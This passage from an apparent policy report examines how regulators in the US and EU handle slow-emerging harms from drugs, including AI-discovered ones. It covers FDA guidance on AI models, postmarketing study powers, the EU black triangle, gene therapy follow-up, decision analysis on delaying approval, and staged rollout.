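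Even twenty AI-discovered drugs would be too few for a fair comparison with ordinary ones. Suppose 5% of ordinary drugs have a slow harm and AI doubles the figure to 10%, a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 drugs of each kind, all used by enough people for long enough to reveal the harm. Roland counts 79 new active substances that reached patients worldwide in 2025. At that rate, AI would have to discover every new drug for more than five years to supply 430, and researchers would still have to wait for the harms to appear.

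## What do current rules require of AI-discovered treatments?

Drug regulators in the United States and the European Union do not treat a drug differently because AI found it. A company applying for approval has to describe the molecule, how it makes the drug and how it tested it, but not how it came up with the idea. Regulators have begun to write rules for AI that produces evidence about a drug, such as a prediction that the drug won't damage the liver. For slow harms, those rules matter much less than regulators' general powers to order studies and restrict use after approval, which apply to any new drug.

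### Seven steps for judging an AI model

The FDA set out its approach in a draft guidance document, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI models that companies use to support a claim about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It explicitly leaves out drug discovery, along with office tasks such as drafting an application. For models within its scope, the FDA recommends seven steps:

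1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role, and say what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that its results are credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The third step assesses risk by combining how heavily a decision relies on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. The result determines how much work the later steps involve. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in the early trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants to send home. Nothing else would inform the choice and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is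 high. In the other example, a model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could be serious, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium.

The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for full details of a high-risk model's design, training data and testing, including proof that the company tested it on data not used for training. If the model falls short for its intended use, the company can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change its approach or give up on that use.

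Whether the guidance applies to a piece of software depends on how the software is used. It does not apply when a chemist uses a toxicity model to choose among 10,000 candidate molecules, but it does if the company later offers the FDA that model's prediction in place of an animal study. This division is mostly sensible, though it leaves the FDA with no routine way to learn which properties the developer selected for most strongly.

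The seven steps would give some protection against careless claims about slow-emerging harm. Suppose a company wants to replace a two-year rat study with an AI prediction that its pill does not cause cancer. The risk is high because regulators would rely mainly on the prediction and an error would have serious consequences. In step four, the company would have to compare the model's predictions with known results for other drugs, but very few drugs have good records of cancer after decades of human use. Old rat studies would only show that the model predicts cancer in rats, so a strict reviewer would probably ask for more evidence.

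However, the guidance is not binding, and the FDA seems not to have finalized it by early December 2026. The comment period closed in April 2025, and more than a year later Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, noted that it was still a draft. The agency does have experience with the subject, having received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

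### The joint principles and the changes at the FDA

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published a shared set of ten short, general principles (FDA, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, 2026). Under these principles, companies should define what each AI system is for, match their checks to its risk, document where its data came from, and explain its limits in plain language. Like the draft guidance, the principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence. Their list of stages runs from nonclinical testing to monitoring after approval and does not mention discovery.

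One principle calls for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation of the AI system, whose accuracy can decline when new data differ from the data it learned from. Monitoring the drug in the same way would help detect slow harms, but the principle doesn't cover the drug. A company could follow all ten principles and recheck its software every year without ever contacting anyone who had taken the pill.

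Henderson points out that the EMA, unlike the FDA, does not exclude discovery from its framework. But in a 2024 paper on AI, the EMA described discovery as a potentially low-risk use, because the company usually bears most of the consequences when a model performs poorly at that stage. That is true when a molecule fails in trials, but a molecule whose harms emerge slowly is likely to pass its trials and then harm the people who take it.

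Any further FDA action will come from an agency that keeps changing leaders. The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026. His temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In between, the White House withdrew its nominee for permanent commissioner, Heidi Overton, after support among Senate Republicans wavered (Scripps News, 2026, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*). Sara Brenner is now acting commissioner. Some analysts think the FDA will have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

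The FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, has left too. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft guidance lists as a contact, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI work (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Diamantas said in the summer that AI remained a top priority. In November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI "a key priority". Under a presidential order, the agency now calls AI "super intelligence".

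The turnover will probably delay the final guidance. It should have less effect on slow harms, because much of what Makary promoted was AI for the FDA's own staff, such as a tool that summarises reports. The agency's powers over drugs already on sale come from an act of Congress and do not lapse when a commissioner leaves. But an acting commissioner may be reluctant to use them if that means a long dispute with a manufacturer.

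### What the FDA can order after approval

Those powers date mainly from a 2007 law, passed after the rofecoxib affair. Before then, the FDA could require studies after approval only in special cases, and otherwise relied on companies' promises. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* still distinguishes a "postmarketing requirement", a study that the law obliges a company to do, from a "postmarketing commitment", a study that the company has only agreed to in writing.

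FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments Legislative Background* lists three purposes for which the agency can order a study or trial: to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to identify an unexpected serious risk when available data suggest one is possible. FDA can order the study at approval, or later if new safety information emerges. The company must then supply a timetable and report regularly on progress.

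The third purpose is the most useful for slow harms because it doesn't require anyone to have been injured yet. But the FDA still needs some data suggesting a risk. Worrying tumours in rats would count, but it is less clear whether an unfamiliar target or the prospect of healthy people taking the drug for thirty years would be enough alone. The FDA can order a study only if ordinary reports and its health-record system would not be sufficient, and a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not be. For a small increase in a common disease, it could make a strong case for a trial, since the hormone studies showed how badly observational data can mislead.

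The second power is a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a programme of special conditions on a drug's use. The conditions can range from a leaflet to compulsory training for doctors, regular tests and a register of every patient. When deciding whether a drug needs one of these programmes, the U.S. Code requires the FDA to consider how many people will probably use the drug, how serious their condition is, how much benefit to expect and how long they will take it. The FDA must also consider how common the feared injury already is among those people and whether the active ingredient is new.

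These are almost exactly the features that make slow harm dangerous. A new anti-ageing pill would score badly on nearly all of them, whether or not AI had found it. U.S. Code (2011) also counts birth defects as serious harm, so the law covers the children of people who take the pill. The law is weakest on harms that take many years to appear. It requires companies to assess each programme after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, and the FDA can end the assessments after three years if it thinks the risks are under control. A cancer that takes ten years to develop would first appear after the last compulsory assessment.

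Both powers also apply only to medicines. The FDA says it can require studies of approved prescription drugs and biological products. Fisetin and spermidine, two of the compounds in the REPROGRAM ageing trial, are already sold as dietary supplements, and their sellers have no such duties. If AI finds a promising compound in a food plant, a company might prefer to sell it as a supplement.

### How often companies finish the studies

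At the end of the 2024 financial year, 70% of open required studies (1,147 of 1,636) were on schedule, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. The figure was 80% for studies that companies had promised but were not required to do.

A study that isn't due to report until 2035 can count as "on schedule" today, so the record of older studies is more informative. Of the 316 studies the FDA required in 2018, companies had completed 112 (35%) about six years later, and 75 (24%) were delayed. Most of the rest were presumably still running to plan, as one would expect if the FDA had asked for long follow-up. But a delay does more damage when a harm is slow to appear. By the formula used earlier, if 2 million people start a drug each year and it harms 1 in 1,000 of them, a study that reports three years late allows another 6,000 injuries.

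The FDA can fine a company that misses its deadlines without good reason. The maximum for a single set of proceedings is $10 million, which is small next to the sales of a successful preventive drug. The agency could also treat the drug as unlawfully labelled, which would in theory stop sales, but that is a drastic step when patients depend on the drug and nobody has shown it to be harmful.

### Europe's risk plans and the black triangle

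European rules come closer to requiring companies to state what they don't know about a drug. Every application for a new medicine must include a risk management plan that lists the drug's important known risks, important potential risks and important missing information, which can include the effects of long-term use. The plan must also describe how the company will study or reduce each problem, and regulators can require changes before and after approval.

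Regulators can also make a post-authorisation safety study a condition of the licence or demand one later. The study can be a trial, a registry or an analysis of health records. If it is not a trial, the EMA's safety committee normally reviews the design before work starts. This review is useful because a company has little reason to choose a design that is good at finding harm in its own product.

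The most visible European measure is an upside-down black triangle. Since 2013 it has appeared in the leaflets of medicines under additional monitoring, with a sentence encouraging patients and doctors to report side effects. All new active substances carry it, so an AI-discovered drug nearly always would. But it mainly encourages spontaneous reports, which are poor at revealing common diseases that appear late. The triangle is also normally removed after five years. In the WHI trial, breast cancers in the treated group began to outnumber those in the placebo group in year four, so women and their doctors would have had about a year to notice the increase before the triangle was removed.

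### Fifteen years of follow-up for gene therapy

The nearest precedent for monitoring patients for harms that take years to appear comes from gene therapy. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London treated about twenty boys born without a working immune system. They used a virus to insert a healthy gene into the boys' blood-forming cells. The treatment worked for most of them, but five developed leukaemia within six years because the virus had inserted its genetic material next to genes that can cause cancer and switched them on.

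In guidance from 2020, the FDA recommends that developers follow trial participants for 15 years if the treatment permanently inserts genes into their DNA, and for up to 15 years if it edits their genes. Doctors should examine participants at least once a year for the first five years. For the next ten years, a yearly telephone call or questionnaire may be enough. If the treatment is delivered by a common type of virus that rarely inserts itself into DNA, the FDA recommends up to five years of follow-up.

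Later evidence supports the long follow-up. Skysona is a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease. By 2024, seven of the 67 boys who had received it in trials had developed blood cancers. Doctors diagnosed six of the cancers within five years of treatment and the seventh after more than seven years.

| Measure | How long it normally lasts |
|---|---|
| EU black triangle | Five years |
| Compulsory assessments of a US risk programme | Until the seventh year, or three years if the FDA is satisfied |
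| US required study | Until a deadline the FDA sets for each study |
| FDA recommendation for gene-inserting therapies | 15 years |

The FDA based the length of follow-up for gene therapies on how the treatment works and how long its effects on the body could last, without waiting for each new product to injure someone. A regulator could use the same reasoning for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

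But late harms are much easier to detect in gene therapy. Its developers treat dozens or hundreds of people, usually once, in specialist hospitals that can identify every patient. The patients are seriously ill and have good reason to stay in touch. Blood cancer is also rare in children, so a few cases are enough to suggest a problem. Even 15 years of follow-up is not always long enough. The average DES daughter with clear-cell cancer was 19 at diagnosis, so a study that followed the daughters for 15 years from birth would have ended before most of the cases appeared.

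### Pressure for speed

While these long studies run, governments are trying to get new drugs to patients sooner. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA proposed a faster route from identifying a drug to first testing it in people. It also told companies that they often submit more manufacturing data than an early trial needs, and that submitting less could save six to 12 months. The agency has separately proposed a pilot programme for AI in early trials, but companies and academics have asked it to explain what the pilot is for, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. These changes mostly affect the period before the main trials, so they do little to reduce what regulators know about slow harms.

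In 2026 the FDA approved orforglipron, a daily weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly that did not come from AI, about 50 days after the company applied. The agency reviewed it under a scheme for drugs that it considers national priorities. Reviews of new drugs usually take ten to 12 months.

The shorter review did not shorten the trials. In the main trial, about 2,200 people took orforglipron for up to 72 weeks and about 950 took a placebo. By the rule of three, a harm that occurred in none of the 2,200 could still have a risk as high as about 1 in 730 over that time. The trial also could not show harms that take ten years to appear, and a normal review would have left both limits in place.

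A fast review can reduce scrutiny of the data that do exist. The FDA's own analysis found the extra cancers in the lorcaserin trial, and reviewers are less likely to notice something like that in seven weeks than in ten months.

More is also known about orforglipron than its quick approval suggests. It acts on the same receptor as injected drugs that people with diabetes have used since 2005, so doctors have about twenty years of experience with drugs that target this receptor, but much less with this kind of molecule. Pfizer abandoned two pills aimed at the same receptor after trials showed signs of liver damage, which the injections had given little reason to expect. People also tend to regain weight when they stop, so many users will have reason to stay on the drug for far longer than anyone did in the trials.

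A 2025 Montana law lets licensed clinics sell treatments that have completed only phase 1 trials. A 2018 federal law already allowed something similar, but only for people with life-threatening diseases. Montana's patients do not have to be seriously ill. Campaigners for longer lifespans were among the Montana law's main supporters. Rentosertib has completed phase 1, so a Montana clinic could in principle offer it to a healthy customer if Insilico agreed to supply it. Federal limits on moving unapproved drugs between states may keep the number of such treatments small.

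Orforglipron's benefit is well established, and the uncertainty begins after about a year and a half. A phase 1 trial often gives people a drug for only days or weeks, so a Montana customer may not know whether the treatment works, let alone what it does after ten years. The clinics are unlikely to produce the missing evidence. The FDA gains the power to order studies when it approves a drug, and it has not approved these products. The clinics also have no comparison group for their customers, many of whom will travel home to other states, where their doctors may never learn what they took.

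### Matching the evidence to the uncertainty

In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, August 2026), Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer who advises regulators, proposed a way to reconcile speed with caution. They were responding to Anthropic's suggestion that a new AI model could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. They argue that faster design does little to shorten the work of proving that a drug is safe and effective, and that companies will press the FDA to accept smaller trials or none.

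They want the FDA to say what uncertainty each major piece of evidence it demands should resolve. The FDA should then accept a well-tested model, laboratory data or a small study if that can resolve the uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can. Their example of an unnecessary trial is one for a biosimilar, a near-copy of an existing biological drug, because laboratory comparisons can sometimes show that the two drugs are so alike that a patient trial adds little. But no computer prediction could replace a trial of an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people.

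The proposal works well for questions that a trial can answer in time, but less well for late harm. Suppose we don't know whether a pill causes cancer after ten years of use. A model can't settle this, because models should be tested against real patient outcomes, as Epstein and Niazi rightly argue, and hardly any exist for this question. A randomised trial could, but the drug would have to stay off the market for more than a decade. So the FDA would have to either approve the drug without an answer or refuse it.

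Epstein and Niazi say that monitoring must continue after approval, but they don't specify how long or by what method. Their principle that the FDA should name each uncertainty suggests an answer. The agency would also have to name the uncertainties that remained at approval, much as a European risk plan lists missing information. Each could then have its own study, lasting as long as the effect might take to appear. The 15-year rule for gene therapy already works this way. For a pill meant for healthy people, the list would always include "effects after ten years of use," which a company could not settle with a three-year study.

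Applying the principle too literally is risky because trials often reveal harms that nobody was looking for, as those of odanacatib and lorcaserin did. A regulator who asked only for the smallest study that could answer the stated question would very likely have missed odanacatib's extra strokes. The list of uncertainties therefore needs to include harms that nobody has thought of, and a large, long trial is hard to replace as a way of finding them.

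## When does waiting for long-term evidence cost more than it saves?

While a long trial runs, people who would have benefited from the drug go without it, and some may die. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much the drug would help its users, how likely a hidden harm is, and whether waiting would reveal it.

### Two errors, and who notices them

A regulator can err by releasing a harmful or useless product or by withholding a good one. In 1973 the economist Stanley Lebergott told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "choosing one set of deaths and suffering and illness and cost against another". Seidman (1977) explained in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that politicians rarely see it that way because people injured by a drug can testify and show photographs of their injuries, while people who die because a drug is held up usually never learn that it existed. Alexander Schmidt,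 then head of the FDA, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking its approvals were too frequent to count.

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says the victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard". Women who put up with severe hot flushes after 2002 because their doctors had become afraid of hormones were also easy to overlook. Occasionally the victims make themselves visible, as in Econlib's account of AIDS activists chanting "No more deaths!" outside the FDA's headquarters in October 1988.

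But the victims of slow harms can be just as hard to identify as the people harmed by delay. Nobody can say which women developed breast cancer because of the combined hormone pill. Seidman noted that a bias towards visible victims can also lead to too little protection when the people at risk can't be identified. So the usual claim that regulators are too cautious is fairly convincing for visible harms like thalidomide's, but much less convincing for a small increase in a common disease.

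### The case against slow approval

In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. He put the net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

Peltzman used sales to judge whether the missing drugs would have worked. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before 1962, they would have prescribed them less as they gained experience. But demand four years after launch was about the same as at the start, so he concluded that there had been little waste. By Seidman's account, Peltzman thought the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs and cost them $350 million to $450 million. He was more tentative about safety, but suspected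 that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of disasters in return for faster progress.

The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady, that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs, and that Americans were not missing any valuable drug. It gave up the last claim in 1974, when the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some medicines sold only abroad were improvements. Gieringer, himself a critic of the FDA, reported better objections in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985). The slowdown had begun some months before the law took effect, and other countries had a similar one. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a drug does for health, since DES could easily have counted as useful by that measure.

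Later critics measured the harm of delay in lives rather than dollars. Gieringer assumed that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year results in 1,000 deaths. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the faster reviews that followed a 1992 law had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

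This is a good argument for reviewing applications faster but a weak one for shortening trials, because a faster review can use the same data. The estimate also leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

Practolol, a British heart drug, shows how such a count can go wrong. In 1973, senators pressed Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans lacked, and he mentioned practolol. At the time, its absence looked like a pure loss to American patients, but the drug turned out to cause sclerosing peritonitis, a scarring of the lining of the abdomen. Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, examined 201 reported cases and found that the condition appeared about four years after the first dose on average, and in one case after more than eleven. Britain withdrew the drug in December 1975. One bad drug doesn't refute Peltzman, since the other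 drugs that Americans were missing may have done more good than practolol did harm.

### The same hidden harm in healthy and sick users

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new pill has a hidden harm. If the harm exists, it will strike 1 user in 50 and cost each of them ten years of healthy life. The expected loss per user is

0.10 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.02 years, or about a week.

A sick patient who gains a full year from the pill should take it at once, but a healthy user who gains only 0.01 years, about four days, should wait because she would lose more than that by taking it now.

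Now suppose that waiting halves the benefit but shows for certain whether the harm exists. The pill has a 90% chance of proving safe, in which case the healthy user takes it and gains 0.005 years. Otherwise she refuses it and loses nothing. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045 years.

The sick patient would take the pill even if the harm were real. He would lose 0.2 years to it on average (0.02 × 10) and would still have half a year to gain. If he waits, he therefore loses six months and learns nothing that would change his decision.

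| Expected result, in years of healthy life | Take it now | Never take it | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy user | −0.01 | 0 | +0.0045 |
| Sick patient | +0.98 | 0 | +0.48 |

Every estimate in this comparison is uncertain. Trials measure the benefit, but often only through a surrogate endpoint. Until researchers know what the harm is, they can only guess how many people it will affect and how badly. Waiting may also fail to reveal the harm, especially if the harm is an increase in an already common disease.

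The size of the benefit is what separates the sick patient from the healthy user, and it is so large for him that even a certain harm would not change the answer. For the healthy user, the decision depends mostly on the chance that a harm exists:

| Chance that the harm exists | Healthy user takes it now | Healthy user waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.0080 | +0.0050 |
| 4% | +0.0020 | +0.0048 |
| 10% | −0.0100 | +0.0045 |

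Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of harm is above about 2.6%. Changing the other inputs would move that threshold, but the chance of harm is the input researchers know least about. For a drug with an unfamiliar target, nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance. The record of past drugs is of limited help because it leaves out undiscovered harms.

Off-label prescribing also makes it hard for a regulator to decide separately for sick and healthy people. If 1,000 sick patients take the pill, they gain 980 years between them, but the expected losses among 98,000 healthy people who get it off-label would cancel that gain.

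### The value of keeping the choice open

At a 4% chance of harm, the healthy user gains on average by taking the pill now, but gains more by waiting. Waiting has what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published separately in 1974. Waiting has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision cannot be undone and more can be learned before making it.

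*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about the natural environment, where a developer who destroys a landscape cannot put it back. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the mistake that this concept corrects. A planner who looks only at today's average forecast overlooks that by waiting he could still cancel the project if the news was bad.

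In the 4% example, a user who waits and learns nothing faces a benefit of 0.005 years and an expected loss of 0.008 years, so she refuses the pill and gains nothing. If she learns whether the harm exists, her expected gain is 0.0048 years. This difference is the quasi-option value. It is never negative, but it doesn't always make waiting the best choice. At a 1% chance of harm, it is about 0.002 years, and taking the pill now is still better.

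The case for waiting depends on whether people can undo the exposure. If a drug is dangerous only after long use, a user risks little by starting now, because she can stop when a warning comes. For a patient with lung fibrosis, waiting is the irreversible choice because she may die before the results arrive.

The theory's main limit is that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone went ahead. Sometimes the only way to get the information is to go ahead. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out how much oil is there, which strengthens the case for some development.

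Evidence about slow harms comes mostly from people using the treatment. If everybody waits ten years, nobody finds out what ten years of use does to people. A healthy person who waits learns whether a pill is safe only because others have taken it. But researchers can learn a lot from thousands of users without exposing millions, and staged release is an attempt to do this.

### Should milder diseases need stronger evidence?

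Regulators normally set the bar for a trial so that a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be to minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

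An earlier working paper of the same name, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. It measures health losses on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07, a figure for the side effects of medical treatment in general. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. If a new drug has a 50% chance of working, the best cut-off for the trial's z-score is

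*z* = *d*/2 − ln(severity ÷ 0.07)/*d*

where *d* is the average z-score the trial would produce if the drug worked. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group and *d* is about 2.83. The cut-off is then about 0.6, far below the usual 1.96, and a useless drug would pass 28% of the time. The same method gives these results for other diseases:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
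|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

A preventive pill for healthy people would sit below the bottom row of the table. With a severity of 0.01 and a trial the size of the prostate cancer trial, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.4%, which is roughly six times stricter than current practice.

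The looser thresholds would let more useless drugs through. If half of all candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer were useless, about 22% of those approved would be useless too. The results are also sensitive to guesses. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works were 60% instead of 50%, the threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes an old objection to this approach, that the consequences of a trial's outcome are too uncertain for anyone to value them meaningfully. Companies would also react to new thresholds, and looser ones could make it profitable to test weaker candidates. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models how approval rules affect companies' incentives and, through them, the quality of approved drugs.

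The model counts side effects only when a drug does not work, which is its most serious gap for slow harms. It assigns no harm to a drug that works but causes cancer ten years later. Odanacatib prevented fractures and the combined hormone pill relieved hot flushes, so both would have passed a stricter test of whether they worked. The analysis gives good support to the principle that the standard of evidence should depend on who will take the drug, but its percentages don't show how long a trial should last.

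Regulators are unlikely to adopt such thresholds soon. The FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026, but the first design method it offers is to match the conventional false-positive rate, a choice that *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) describes in a somewhat disappointed tone. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists smaller and shorter trials among the practical benefits of Bayesian designs. For a drug given to healthy people, smaller, shorter trials would make a slow harm even easier to miss.

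### What an adult can agree to

People differ in how much risk they will accept, so Gieringer proposed that the FDA inform patients and let them choose. Companies would sell new drugs with a warning about unknown reactions. His example was the arthritis drug Oraflex, which came off the market in 1982 after harming 61 British and 11 American patients. Patients could not have known it was relatively untested unless a doctor or pharmacist happened to tell them. Some patients said nothing else had helped them as much.

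This works best when the risk is known. A woman with severe hot flushes can weigh them against nine extra breast cancers per 10,000 users a year. If the risk is unknown, no one can give her a number to weigh. An adult can reasonably accept an unknown risk, as volunteers in first trials do, but only if someone accurately explains what isn't known. Saying that a drug has "no known long-term risks" doesn't explain this, because it is true of any drug that nobody has taken for long. She needs to hear how many people have taken the drug, for how long, and which harms the trials could not have detected.

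Even well-informed consent has limits when a healthy person takes an optional pill. She can stop taking it, but she may not be able to undo the exposure. The company that supplies most of her information profits if she says yes. Private decisions like hers also don't produce evidence for anyone else unless researchers keep track of the people who make them. These limits justify asking for more evidence before companies sell such a pill to millions of people, though they don't justify banning every optional risk.

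Unborn children cannot consent to the risks of a drug their mothers take. The FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative, but Seidman reports that American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 624 of them pregnant. The law did not require the doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

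Congress tightened the rules on consent in 1962, but a warning about DES would have protected children only if their mothers had refused the drug. A child in the womb cannot refuse a drug or stop taking it. Parents often make medical decisions for their children, usually on the grounds that the treatment is good for the child. Doctors wrongly believed this was true of DES, but nobody could make that claim about an anti-ageing pill that a woman takes for herself.

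Pregnant women still need medicines, because an untreated illness can also harm the child. But a healthy woman can usually wait to take an optional pill until she has finished having children. She loses little by waiting, and doing so removes the risk to her children.

### A pandemic vaccine

In a pandemic, healthy people have much more to gain than usual from a vaccine. Suppose a 65-year-old has a 1% chance of dying of the infection within a year, death would take 15 years off their life, and a vaccine prevents 80% of deaths. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.8 × 15 = 0.12 years, six times the expected loss of 0.02 years in the earlier example. Waiting a year would lose nearly all of that gain.

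Vaccination can also protect other people and let normal life resume. Mulligan concluded that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", partly because it helped the wider economy. He also argued that critics of fast approval tend to miss that people who can't yet get a vaccine turn to unproven remedies outside the FDA's control.

The calculation is much closer for children. A child with a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying from the disease and 70 years to lose would gain only about 0.001 years from the vaccine on average. That is far below the expected loss of 0.02 years from a 10% chance of hidden harm, but 10% is much too high for a harm this serious with most vaccines, because people take only a few doses and injuries usually appear within weeks or months, as narcolepsy did after Pandemrix. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.0002 years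 and the vaccine is still worth having. When a disease mainly kills old people, it makes sense to vaccinate them first and study their results before vaccinating children.

Researchers can avoid much of this dilemma with pEVAC-PS, the computer-designed coronavirus vaccine. They can test it before the next pandemic, while waiting does little harm, and follow the volunteers for years. If they do, regulators may already have long-term data when they need to decide quickly.

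### A drug against ageing

Supporters of longevity drugs can argue that delay is deadly here too, because ageing kills more people than any pandemic. They would be right if a pill added three years to everyone's life, as in Zhavoronkov's example, since the gain would be 150 times the expected loss of 0.02 years. No trial has shown such a gain. Even a 1% chance of three extra years would be worth 0.03 years, which is still more than the expected loss, but a drug powerful enough to slow ageing might also shorten life, and a 1% chance of losing three years would cancel the gain. A better reading on an ageing clock makes the gain only a little more likely.

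A vaccine's benefit shows within months, long before any slow harm. An ageing drug's benefit takes years to appear, so a trial long enough to show that people live longer would also reveal many of the drug's slow harms. Waiting for that trial is therefore easier to justify than waiting for ten-year data on a vaccine.

Waiting for long-term evidence makes more sense for younger people than for older ones. A 45-year-old who waits ten years still has most of the possible benefit ahead of her. An 80-year-old may not live to see the results, and has less to fear from delayed harms because she has less time to develop a slow cancer and will not have more children. Older people can therefore reasonably go first while younger people wait to see what happens to them. However, a trial in 80-year-olds is unlikely to reveal a harm that takes 20 years to appear, which is the kind 45-year-olds have the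 most reason to fear.

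## What monitoring and staged rollout should be required?

Letting older people take an ageing drug before younger ones is a form of staged rollout, in which a product reaches larger groups only as evidence of its safety builds up. A regulator has to decide which products to release this way, how many people may take them at first, and what evidence would justify giving them to more people. No regulator seems to have put a drug for healthy people through a complete staged rollout, but governments and companies have tried most of the parts separately, mainly with vaccines.

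### Which products should face extra oversight?

AI origin would be the easiest trigger to write into law. A regulator could establish it with one question on the application form, and the extra duties would apply before the product had injured anyone. There is also some reason to worry about drugs whose developers trained their software on the same incomplete data.

But AI origin would be a poor trigger. It would have missed both DES and the combined hormone pill. Companies would argue for years over borderline cases such as zasocitinib, and some would play down what their software did. It would also treat rentosertib the same way whether the user was dying of lung fibrosis or wanted to slow ageing. Features of the product and its users separate these cases much better:

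| Product and use | AI-discovered | Healthy users | Years of use | New target or type of drug | Hard to reverse | Exposure in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES in pregnancy | No | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combined hormone pill for prevention | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Zasocitinib for psoriasis | Borderline | No | Yes | No | Unknown | Possible |
| Rentosertib for lung fibrosis | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unlikely |
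| Rentosertib to slow ageing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Possible |
| pEVAC-PS vaccine | Borderline | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Possible |

Monitoring and staged rollout matter most for healthy users, because they have the least to gain and usually live long enough to suffer a slow harm. Seriously ill patients have much less reason to wait, so these requirements shouldn't apply to products that only they will take.

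Long use matters because damage can build up with each dose, and because trials before approval seldom last more than a year or two. But a short course can also cause harm that emerges slowly, as DES did. If a drug acts on a new target, nobody has decades of experience with similar drugs. A familiar target is only mildly reassuring. The combined pill contained close relatives of hormones that women's bodies make, and it still raised the risk of breast cancer.

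If a product's effects end when people stop taking it, even a late warning can protect most users. Regulators can't tell whether an undiscovered harm is reversible, but they usually know whether a product alters genes, trains the immune system or acts on developing organs. Exposure in pregnancy is a special case because the child never agreed to take the product and may show no injury for decades.

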